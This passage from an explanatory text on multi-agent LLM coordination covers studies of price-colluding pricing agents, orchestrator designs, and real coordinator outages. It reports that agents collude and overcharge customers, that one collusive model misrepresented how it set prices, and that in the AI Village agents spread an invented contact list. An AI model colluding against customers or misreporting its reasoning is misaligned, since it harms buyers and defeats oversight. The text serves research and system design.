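When sellers' agents cooperate to keep prices high, customers pay more. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language-model agents set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the competitor was also an AI. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

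In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The table shows two benchmarks alongside the average price and profit over the last 50 rounds of 21 runs. Each unit cost the seller 1.

| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.2 agents | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| One monopolist owning both sellers | 1.92 | 33.7 |

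The agents' prices were 22% above the competitive level. If both sellers charged the full monopoly price, their combined gain would be about 23 per round, while the experiment's demand formula implies that their customers would lose about 39. As in the earlier retail example, monopoly pricing would count as an improvement if the price of anarchy were based only on the sellers' results.

The agents kept prices up much as human cartels do. In the original runs with GPT-4, an agent tended to follow its competitor's price cuts and increases, and some agents wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, the experimenters reset past runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. With a sentence about undercutting the competitor, it set a lower price.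 The price increase was only about 5% of a monopolist's markup, so the stated aim of avoiding price wars explains only part of the behaviour.

The wording of the instructions mattered here too. GPT-4 agents whose instructions stressed profit a second time earned close to monopoly profits. Agents reminded that lower prices sell more units charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The agents raised their prices without any hint about cooperating, which the agents in the bandwidth game had needed. A shopkeeper could therefore use such an agent in good faith and still overcharge customers.

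Fish and colleagues also had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. In equilibrium, both bid its full value and make no profit. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below its value and kept an average of 11.5% of it as profit. Agents reminded that higher bids are more likely to win kept only 0.6%. Low bids may be harder to sustain in a market with many agents, but an operator who replaces a coordinator with an auction can't assume that language-model agents will compete just because the rules reward it.

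Collusion may also be harder in real markets because sellers differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. But instructions may not be enough to make an agent impatient. When Fish and colleagues told both GPT-4 agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under otherwise similar instructions. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when the two agents had different instructions, or when one seller had a better product.

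*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers and found that honest reasoning and competitive pricing did not go together. The most collusive model openly reported that it meant to cooperate, but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its decision process most accurately also charged more than the competitive price. Anyone who supervises such a market therefore can't rely on the agents' reasoning to detect collusion, and has to compare their prices with an estimate of what prices would be under real competition.

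## Whether an orchestrator improves teams of language-model agents

Most teams of language-model agents have one owner and one task, so selfishness and collusion matter less than whether the work is checked. An orchestrator can check it, but the money spent on the orchestrator could instead pay for a single agent to think for longer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator succeeded 81% more often than a single agent at financial analysis, but only half as often at planning a sequence of steps.

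### Team designs against a single agent

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and the four team designs described earlier (independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid) on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four of the sets and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Each team had three working agents. The table gives the share of tasks completed on five of the sets.

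| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |

On the sixth set, which consisted of command-line tasks, a single agent completed 34%, an independent team 35% and a centralised team 28%. Averaged over all six sets, a single agent completed 45.5%, the centralised team 44% and the independent team 38%. On average, therefore, teams with an orchestrator did better than teams whose agents worked in isolation, but no better than a single agent.

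The financial tasks divide naturally into separate parts. A single agent searched the news and then company filings, and ran out of turns before it had covered enough. In a centralised team, one agent read regulatory news, another read filings and a third looked at the effects on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Central coordination improved performance on these tasks by 80.8%. On web research, debate among equals did best, with a gain of 9.2%.

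The planning tasks can't be usefully divided among agents. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. The orchestrator had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall, although only the third had anything useful to do. Every team design did worse than the single agent on these tasks, by between 39% (the hybrid team) and 70% (the independent team).

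The overheads reported earlier, 285% for a centralised team and 515% for a hybrid one, count these extra turns. One agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If they all used 4,800 tokens per task, one agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110, which leaves little room for reasoning. Their token use may not have been matched that closely, since Kim and colleagues also report that the centralised team had less than a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as one agent.

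### What the check catches

Error amplification is the factor by which a team's errors exceed those of one agent working alone. Kim and colleagues put it at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They used the text the agents produced while working to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. A factor of 17 would be impossible by that measure, because one agent already fails at more than half of the tasks.

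The difference between designs comes from whether the agents' work is checked before it is combined. In an independent team, one agent's wrong figure goes straight into the answer. An orchestrator can catch contradictions by first comparing the agents' reasoning, and debating agents can catch them by challenging one another. Designs with a check made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The table gives the rate of each kind of error.

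| Kind of error | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12–19% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated rounding or unit mistakes | 21–24% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out facts established earlier | 16–25% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misread messages and clashes over tasks | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The orchestrator did best overall, but debate came close, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking the agents' work rather than from central coordination. More communication isn't always better. In hybrid teams, the rate of misread messages and clashes rose to 12.4%.

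Fewer factual errors did not lead to more finished tasks on average, presumably because checking used up turns that the agents needed for the work. In a statistical model of all 260 combinations, error amplification had no detectable effect on success once the model included other features of the teams. But that test was weak because Kim and colleagues used the same error amplification value for a given team design in all six sets of tasks.

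### Why gains fade when one agent does well

A team has to coordinate whether the task is hard or easy, but it has less to gain on an easy one. If one agent completes 35% of tasks, better teamwork could in principle add 65 percentage points. If one agent completes 80%, it could add at most 20. In the statistical model, the effect of adding agents is

$$(0.040 - 0.236\,P)\cdot\log(1+n)$$

where n is the number of agents and P is one agent's success rate, both on standardised scales. The bracket reaches zero at P = 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the model predicts that extra agents do harm.

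The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, but it is only a rule of thumb. Debating teams gained 5.6% on office work even though one agent already completed 63% of the tasks, and orchestrators lost 19% on command-line tasks even though one agent completed only 34%. The threshold is also uncertain, because the 0.040 in the formula could plausibly be as low as −0.074 or as high as 0.155.

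Kim and colleagues call the fading gains their most robust finding, but this seems too strong. Results from the same set of tasks resemble one another, so the 260 combinations provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. When the analysis allows for this, the p-value of the term behind the threshold rises from 0.004 to 0.105, which is not significant by the usual standard. One term that stays significant shows only that teams do well on tasks that a single agent does well. Another gives some indirect support for the fading gains, since it suggests that designs with high error amplification lose more on those tasks.

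The full model explains 37% of the variation in success on combinations it was not fitted to. A simpler version, which used only the capability of the language model, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. All the measurements of how teams coordinate therefore added about one percentage point. For bug fixing and command-line work, each combination had only 20 tasks, so its success rate could be off by about 20 points in either direction.

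The nine models are now well behind the strongest ones. Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research, and an orchestrator raised GPT-5.2 from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model that did best alone gained least, as the rule predicts. But the statistical model, which had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the older combinations it was tested on, wrongly predicted for all three newer models that the hybrid team would do best. As single agents improve, they will pass the 45% mark on more of today's tasks, and an orchestrator will be harder to justify for those tasks. But people will also give agents harder tasks, on which a single agent will again fail most of the time.

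### Why this is not a price of anarchy

Error amplification is measured against a single agent, so its fall from 17.2 to 4.4 with a coordinator doesn't measure a reduction in the price of anarchy, which compares a selfish equilibrium with the best result the team could achieve. These agents share a goal, so their independent work isn't a selfish equilibrium, and the team's best possible result is unknown.

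This limits what the results imply for agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares failures among agents that serve different people with failures in teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace. Some failures don't occur in the shared teams because they arise only when agents serve different people or have private information. An action that is loyal to the person one agent serves can also be a failure for the person another agent serves.

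### Splitting the work or sharing control

An owner can also delegate some decisions and keep others. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five agents running the same model solved reasoning problems at 15 levels of delegation. At one extreme, a central controller planned the whole request, picked workers and reviewed their results. At the other, whichever agent held the request decided whether to do it, split it or pass it on. At the 13 levels in between, a coordinator split the request into units, then sent each unit to the central or the decentralised system with a set probability.

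| Problems | Fully central | Fully decentralised | Best level in between | Units sent to the decentralised system at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied puzzles) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% | nearly all |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% | about 20% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% | all |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% | half or almost none (tied) |
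| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% | almost none |
| SMFR (further reasoning problems) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% | almost none |

A level between the extremes was best in five of the six rows, but in three of those five, practically every unit went to the same system, which weakens the case for sharing control. These levels differed from the extremes mainly because the coordinator had split the request beforehand. On BBH, the central controller's success rate rose from about 22% to 75% when requests arrived already split. Peng and colleagues caution that they can't isolate the effect of splitting, because the way the system carried out the units and combined the answers also changed.

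The comparison also favours the middle because it sets the best of 13 levels against two extremes, with only two or three runs of each. The lead of 85.6% over 84.1% on MMLU-Pro is smaller than the variation between runs. The larger gaps, such as 73% against 56% on RBench-T, are harder to attribute to chance. Accuracy also varied less between runs for smaller units than for larger ones in every row.

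### Planning without dictating every move

*Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to run a simulated kitchen, where agents fetch ingredients, cook and deliver dishes before the orders expire. In the first, independent agents each chose their own actions. In the second, an orchestrator chose every agent's actions. In the third, a planner wrote a general plan whenever an order arrived, was completed or expired, and the agents then chose their own actions. The table shows the results with six agents.

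| Who decides | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents (Llama-70B) | 40 | $26.00 | 1.5 |
| Orchestrator (GPT-4o) | 40 | $15.80 | 2.5 |
| Orchestrator (Claude 3.7) | 98 | $27.10 | 3.6 |
| Planner (GPT-4o) with Llama-70B agents | 42 | $15.00 | 2.8 |
| Planner (Claude 3.7) with Llama-70B agents | 77 | $15.90 | 4.8 |

The orchestrator running on Claude 3.7 completed the most orders, but the planner on the same model completed nearly four fifths as many for under 60% of the cost. The planner's agents also spent less time idle. An owner who wants a lower cost per order would choose the planner, though the orchestrator might still suit an owner who must avoid late orders.

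The experiment is weaker evidence about central control itself. The orchestrator on GPT-4o completed exactly as many orders as six independent agents on the smaller Llama model, so much of the high score of 98 comes from Claude 3.7 being better at the cooking task. Amayuelas and colleagues didn't test independent agents on Claude 3.7. They found that planners had trouble identifying weak agents, and assigned work better once they knew each agent's success rate. In a simpler test, where the cost of every assignment was known, larger models found the lowest-cost assignment more often than smaller ones. An orchestrator that faces such a problem should probably run a standard algorithm, which always finds that assignment quickly.

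It is unclear whether an owner should spend more on the coordinator or on the workers. In the kitchen, changing the planner from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 raised the count from 42 to 77 with the same workers. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers in all three model families, but only by two to five percentage points. This difference may be because a kitchen needs constant decisions about who does what next, while a web search depends more on how well each worker reads.

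### Who takes which piece of code

Programmers have long known that some work can't be sped up by adding people. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that if a share p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast as one. Five workers can be 3.6 times as fast if 90% of the job can run in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20% can.

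Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this with teams of up to five coding agents, each team running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each job had 20 parts. In some teams the researchers assigned the parts beforehand, and in others the agents claimed parts themselves while talking to one another.

| | Parts assigned beforehand | Agents claim parts |
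|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median delay caused by the slowest agent in a round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

Teams that organised themselves were typically slower than one agent. Their members edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, or started on a part before the parts it depended on were ready. They coped better with slow members than preassigned teams did, because a faster agent could take over unclaimed work. Preassigned teams gained little speed on jobs whose parts had to be done in order. They were only 1.13 times as fast as one agent on these jobs and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

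Mieczkowski and colleagues call the preassigned teams centralised, but the researchers assigned the work themselves, without an orchestrator. They knew in advance which parts depended on which, and their figures leave out the time they spent planning. A real orchestrator would have to discover the dependencies itself, and could get them wrong. A simple rule about turns, like the fixed speaking order in the 16-agent comparison described earlier, may also prevent many of the clashes that an orchestrator would otherwise have to resolve.

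### From a few researchers to hundreds of programmers

Anthropic's research feature, which it described in 2025, has a lead agent that plans a search and starts several subagents to carry it out in parallel. According to the software company ZenML, Anthropic's internal tests found that this team did 90.2% better than a single agent running Claude Opus 4. The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Kim and colleagues found more modest results, but they tried to give every arrangement the same amount of computation, so the two findings are compatible. Anthropic's figure suggests that an orchestrator is a good way to use a large amount of computation on a broad search, but not that it makes better use of a fixed amount.

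Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* warned that such teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, such as most coding. By January 2026 the coding company Cursor had hundreds of agents working on a single program. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the company did this.

Cursor first gave all agents equal status. They claimed tasks in a shared file, which each agent locked while it made changes. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them did about as much work as two or three. Removing the lock helped, but then the agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts. Cursor then separated the roles. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start further planners for particular areas. Each worker finishes one task without talking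 to other workers. A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

With this structure, hundreds of agents wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked every agent's changes and settled conflicts, but dropped it because it held up more work than it fixed. The workers could settle most conflicts themselves. The design that worked set tasks centrally but let the workers decide how to do them, much like the planner in the kitchen.

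Cursor's structure also avoids a problem that Kim and colleagues found in small teams, where the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Their fitted curve gives about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7 for one, and at that rate a team of hundreds would be impractical. Cursor's workers don't talk to one another, so the curve doesn't apply to them. But Lin's report is an engineer's account, not a controlled experiment. The agents used trillions of tokens, and Cursor didn't report what a smaller team would have achieved with the same number. Fortune (2026) adds that Cursor partly credits newer models, which stay coherent for longer, so the change of structure may not explain all of the improvement.

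### Failures that an orchestrator doesn't prevent

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why teams of language-model agents fail. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they first analysed 150 of the teams' logs with the help of human experts and identified 14 kinds of failure. They then labelled a larger set of logs, 1,642 from seven systems according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The failures fall into three groups: badly designed roles and instructions, agents that misunderstand or ignore each other, and poor checking of the result.

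*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* describes the teams in that collection as sharing an orchestrator and a workspace, so the orchestrator evidently didn't prevent these failures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that clearer roles and better orchestration were not enough by themselves. Cemri and colleagues didn't expect better models to be enough either, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their warning that even organisations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if their structure is flawed.

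Checking is the orchestrator's main advantage over agents that work in isolation. In a separate set of logs, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that faulty checks strongly predicted failure. Approving a wrong answer may be worse than not checking it, because the approval gives the owner a reason to trust the answer.

Other designs have their own faults. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied teams that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, an agent that was right could give in to a mistaken majority. When each agent passed its work to the next, later agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast. When the agents had to agree, they tended to settle near the midpoint of their estimates.

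An orchestrator could use such knowledge to pick a design for each part of a job. The one in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) splits a task, estimates how well the available agents can handle each part, and chooses among a single agent, several agents whose answers it combines, a debate, selection from candidate answers, or a review. If the agents can easily handle a part, it may assign just one.

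## What is lost when the coordinator fails

The planner in the price of anarchy never breaks down, but a real coordinator can fail in four ways. It can stop and leave the agents without instructions. It can become a bottleneck, too slow for the number of agents waiting for an answer. It can send wrong orders, which reach every agent at once because all of them obey the same source. An attacker can also take it over and influence every agent that follows it, which can do much more damage than an attack on a single agent. How much is lost in any of these failures depends heavily on what the agents can still do by themselves.

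### How reliable a coordinator has to be

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Set the lowest possible total cost to 1, so that selfish agents in equilibrium cost ρ, the price of anarchy. A working coordinator brings the cost down to a, which is above 1 because the coordinator is not free and its plans are not perfect. With probability q it fails, and the cost is then K. The average cost with a coordinator is (1 − q)a + qK, which is lower than ρ if

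$$q < \frac{\rho - a}{K - a}$$

Suppose the price of anarchy is 1.15 and a working coordinator keeps the total cost to 1.05 times the optimum (a = 1.05). If a failure raises the cost to 10 times the optimum, coordination gives a lower average cost than anarchy as long as the coordinator fails less than about 1.1% of the time, or four days a year. If a failure raises the cost to 100 times the optimum, the limit is 0.1%, or about nine hours a year. The table gives the limit for other values of the price of anarchy, with a = 1.05.

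| Price of anarchy | Highest tolerable failure rate, K = 10 | Highest tolerable failure rate, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.15 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 1.33 | 3.2% | 0.29% |
| 2.15 | 12% | 1.1% |
| 3.51 | 27% | 2.5% |

At 1.05, the best estimate for Boston's roads, this coordinator has nothing to gain even if it never fails.

If the agents go back to selfish play when the coordinator fails, K equals ρ and the limit rises to 100%, so coordination is worthwhile at any lower failure rate. Agents may need time to adjust, but even if that raises K to 1.5, the limit for a price of anarchy of 1.15 is still 22%, over 200 times higher than with K = 100. An owner may therefore gain more from giving agents a good fallback than from making the coordinator more reliable.

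The formula leaves out irreversible harm. It treats a rare disaster as equal to many small delays with the same total loss, but a company that goes bankrupt in the disaster can't recover later. It also treats K as fixed, although K can grow if the agents, or the people who supervise them, lose the ability to act alone because they rarely practice it. And it uses one average loss for all failures, although coordinators may fail when people need them most.

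### One flight plan and two identical computers

On 28 August 2023, the computer system that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control stopped for six hours. The system finds the part of each route that lies in UK airspace and passes the details to the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, asked an independent panel to investigate. The resulting *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

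The airline's plan included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, a waypoint with the code DVL. Eurocontrol, the organisation that distributes flight plans in Europe, had added more waypoints, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. The UK software looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan, then accepted Deauville because the original plan contained the code DVL. But that code referred to Devil's Lake, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated the data as corrupt and shut down.

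The backup computer took over, received the same plan and shut down as well. Both were down about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed course or speed. The limit on flights fell from 360 an hour at 11:00 to 30 an hour at 13:00.

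The repair took so long partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut down the system each time engineers reconnected the system. According to NATS, the company that runs the system, the error log didn't identify the plan. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home because it was a public holiday, and took an hour and a half to arrive. The team didn't contact the manufacturer for more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

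The outage affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but caused no safety incidents. It was the first delay the system had caused since it entered service in September 2018. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans by then, so the cost works out at £5 to £7 per plan. Six hours in nearly five years is a failure rate of about 0.014%, well below most of the limits in the table, even with K = 100. The comparison is loose, because nobody knows the price of anarchy of UK airspace and one failure is too few to estimate a rate. But a large failure doesn't by itself show that a central system was a mistake.

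### Stopping or sending wrong orders

The flight plan system shut down by design, so that wrong data wouldn't reach the controllers. NATS argued that skipping the faulty plan would have been unsafe, because the software couldn't tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The manufacturer added that losing a message can corrupt later messages that amend it. The panel still thought the system should have been able to handle such data, for example by setting it aside, without shutting down.

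A coordinator that stops whenever something looks wrong will fail more often, but each failure may do less damage. In the illustration above, stopping 1% of the time at a cost of 10 adds about 0.09 to the average cost, while sending wrong orders 0.1% of the time at a cost of 100 adds about 0.10. The owner can't tell which policy is better without knowing roughly how costly a wrong order is.

Language-model agents often carry on after an error. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, describes an invented manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. One agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, another reorganises the factory and a third books a fleet of trucks. Each does its own job correctly, but none of them questions the number.

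In a team with an orchestrator, the other agents generally don't see the whole task, so they can't easily notice when the orchestrator has divided it wrongly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up report for the Australian government, cites a study of teams made up of a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed plan in the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. An orchestrator can reduce error amplification by checking its workers, but its own work also needs to be checked.

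### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car sometimes also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but these requests surged and staff fell behind. The delays added to the congestion.

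The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars.

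The formula for server queues used earlier shows how suddenly such a service can fail. Suppose remote staff can answer 100 requests an hour. If 50 arrive an hour, the average delay is 1/(100 − 50) hours, or 72 seconds. At 90 an hour the delay is six minutes, and at 99 it is an hour. Above 100, the queue keeps growing until requests slow down. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts, but that gave little warning of what would happen in a large one.

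Waymo's remote staff had far less control than a planner who chooses every route, since the cars drove themselves and only sometimes asked for confirmation. Even a coordinator with so little control can hold up a whole fleet if the agents wait for its answers. Waymo responded by giving cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should reduce requests, but the company sends such updates to the whole fleet, so a mistake in one could affect every car.

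More independence might not have helped to clear the jam. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam might require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. The power cut is therefore evidence both for letting cars cross junctions by themselves and for having a coordinator clear the jams.

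A similar failure began at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, when driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service started stopping on the roads of Wuhan, China. Reuters (2026) quotes a traffic officer as saying at least 100 cars were involved. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries, and says a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. AP reports that a screen showed one passenger a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours, according to DigiconAsia.

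According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), regulators reportedly suspended new permits for driverless cars in April, when Baidu had still not explained the cause of the outage. DigiconAsia says that the cars suddenly lost their connection, which suggests that a central service failed. But a fault in software installed on every car could also have stopped them all, even without a coordinator. In either case, stopping is reasonable for one faulty car, but 100 cars stopping together can block a city.

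### Independent agents can fail together

Agents without a coordinator can still have other things in common, such as the model they run on. Hammond and colleagues include correlated failures among the risks of networks of AI agents, because a few models power many of the agents. In another invented example from the Gradient Institute's 2025 report, five agents, all versions of the same model, check bank transactions for fraud. Criminals find wording that the model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

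Majority voting gives less protection when agents make the same errors. Suppose each agent judges 80% of cases correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority of five agents is wrong in only about 6% of cases. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, as often as a single agent. Using different models helps less than one might expect. The 2026 report cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time.

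Agents can also pass an error around until it looks like a fact. The AI Village is a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of its agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look it up, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, wasting more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Using a mixture of models didn't stop the error from spreading.

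The Gradient Institute's 2025 report rates team designs on their exposure to six kinds of failure, including shared blind spots, cascading errors and false agreement. Teams with an orchestrator have high exposure to three of the six. Groups that solve a problem together without a leader have high exposure to five, and networks of agents with separate long-term tasks have high exposure to all six. These ratings are Reid and colleagues' judgments, not measurements, but they give some reason to doubt that decentralised systems are automatically more robust.

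Agents that choose for themselves may also depend on the same company to run their models. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that the problems also affected the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed its infrastructure. All three companies fixed the problems within two to three hours, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

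If each service were down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for only about half a minute a year. Such a long overlap is a reason to look for a shared cause, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers have identified none, and it could have been a coincidence. Either way, thousands of agents with different owners and no coordinator can stop at the same moment if they all use the same provider.

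### Backups that fail for different reasons

A backup protects a system only from failures that don't also stop the backup. Suppose a coordinator and its backup are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both are down together 0.01% of the time. If one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, they are down together about 0.11% of the time. That is just above the 0.10% limit in the illustration with a price of anarchy of 1.15 and K = 100, so the coordinator is no longer worth using. A third copy that the same causes would stop would barely help, since those causes account for nearly all of the 0.11%.

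NATS uses different software for main and backup systems where safety depends on them most, such as radar and radio. It told the panel that doing the same for flight plans would cost too much to develop, integrate and test, and neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that did so. The panel recommended a review of this policy. It would have been less expensive to prevent the backup from receiving the flight plan that had stopped the main computer, and the manufacturer agreed with hindsight that the design should have done this.

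The owner of a team of AI agents can run a backup orchestrator on another company's model. This helps if one provider has an outage, but it protects less reliably against wrong orders, because different models often make the same mistakes. An ordinary program that assigns tasks by a fixed rule would probably share fewer of the orchestrator's weaknesses. Its assignments might be worse, but the backup only has to keep K low until the orchestrator recovers.

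### Agents that can carry on alone

Local fallback limits the damage from a failure but doesn't make failures less frequent, and it can be expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff in the busiest seven months of the year to process 80% of the normal number of flight plans by hand. They would have cost £10.75 million a year, or about £53 million over the nearly five years before the failure. The outage cost more than that, but the extra staff would have prevented only part of the disruption, and NATS expected more manual entry to cause more errors. The panel accepted that an expansion that large wasn't justified. It recommended looking for smaller improvements and having skilled engineers on site when air traffic is heavy. NATS would have paid for the extra staff, whereas airlines bore about £65 million of the cost of the outage.

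Software agents can easily keep a fallback rule, but an owner still has to test it with the whole fleet. Waymo's cars had a cautious rule for dark traffic lights that worked well until a large part of the city lost power. A useful test would cut off the coordinator at the busiest time of day and measure the total cost to estimate K. People need practice too. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for humans so that they keep the skills to supervise the agents, and inserting known errors to check whether the supervisors notice them.

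### Limits on the coordinator's reach

An owner can also limit how many agents one coordinator directs. Suppose ten coordinators each run a tenth of a fleet, and each fails as often as a single coordinator would. On average, the same share of the fleet has no instructions, so splitting the fleet helps only if large failures do disproportionately more damage than small ones. If the damage grows with the square of the share affected, ten separate failures of a tenth of the fleet do a tenth as much damage as one failure of the whole fleet. Splitting the fleet loses some efficiency, though in the robot simulations described earlier, several groups did better than one when messages often got lost. It also offers little protection if all ten coordinators run the same software and receive the same faulty input.

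Limits on individual orders help when a coordinator keeps acting on a mistake. In the invented factory, a rule that blocked any purchase more than three times the usual size would have stopped the order for 105,000 units. The 2026 report recommends range checks of this kind, permissions that get narrower each time one agent delegates to another, and saved checkpoints that let an owner undo recent work. However, limits on orders will sometimes block an unusual order that is correct.

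Agents may also keep working unsupervised after their orchestrator has stopped. The 2026 report recommends that an orchestrator pass a shutdown signal on to every agent it has started, and that agents have time limits in case the signal never arrives. This conflicts with local fallback, which relies on agents continuing by themselves. The right choice depends on what an agent is doing when it loses contact. An agent spending its owner's money should probably stop, while a car on an expressway should first get out of the traffic.

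## Who controls the coordinator and whom it serves

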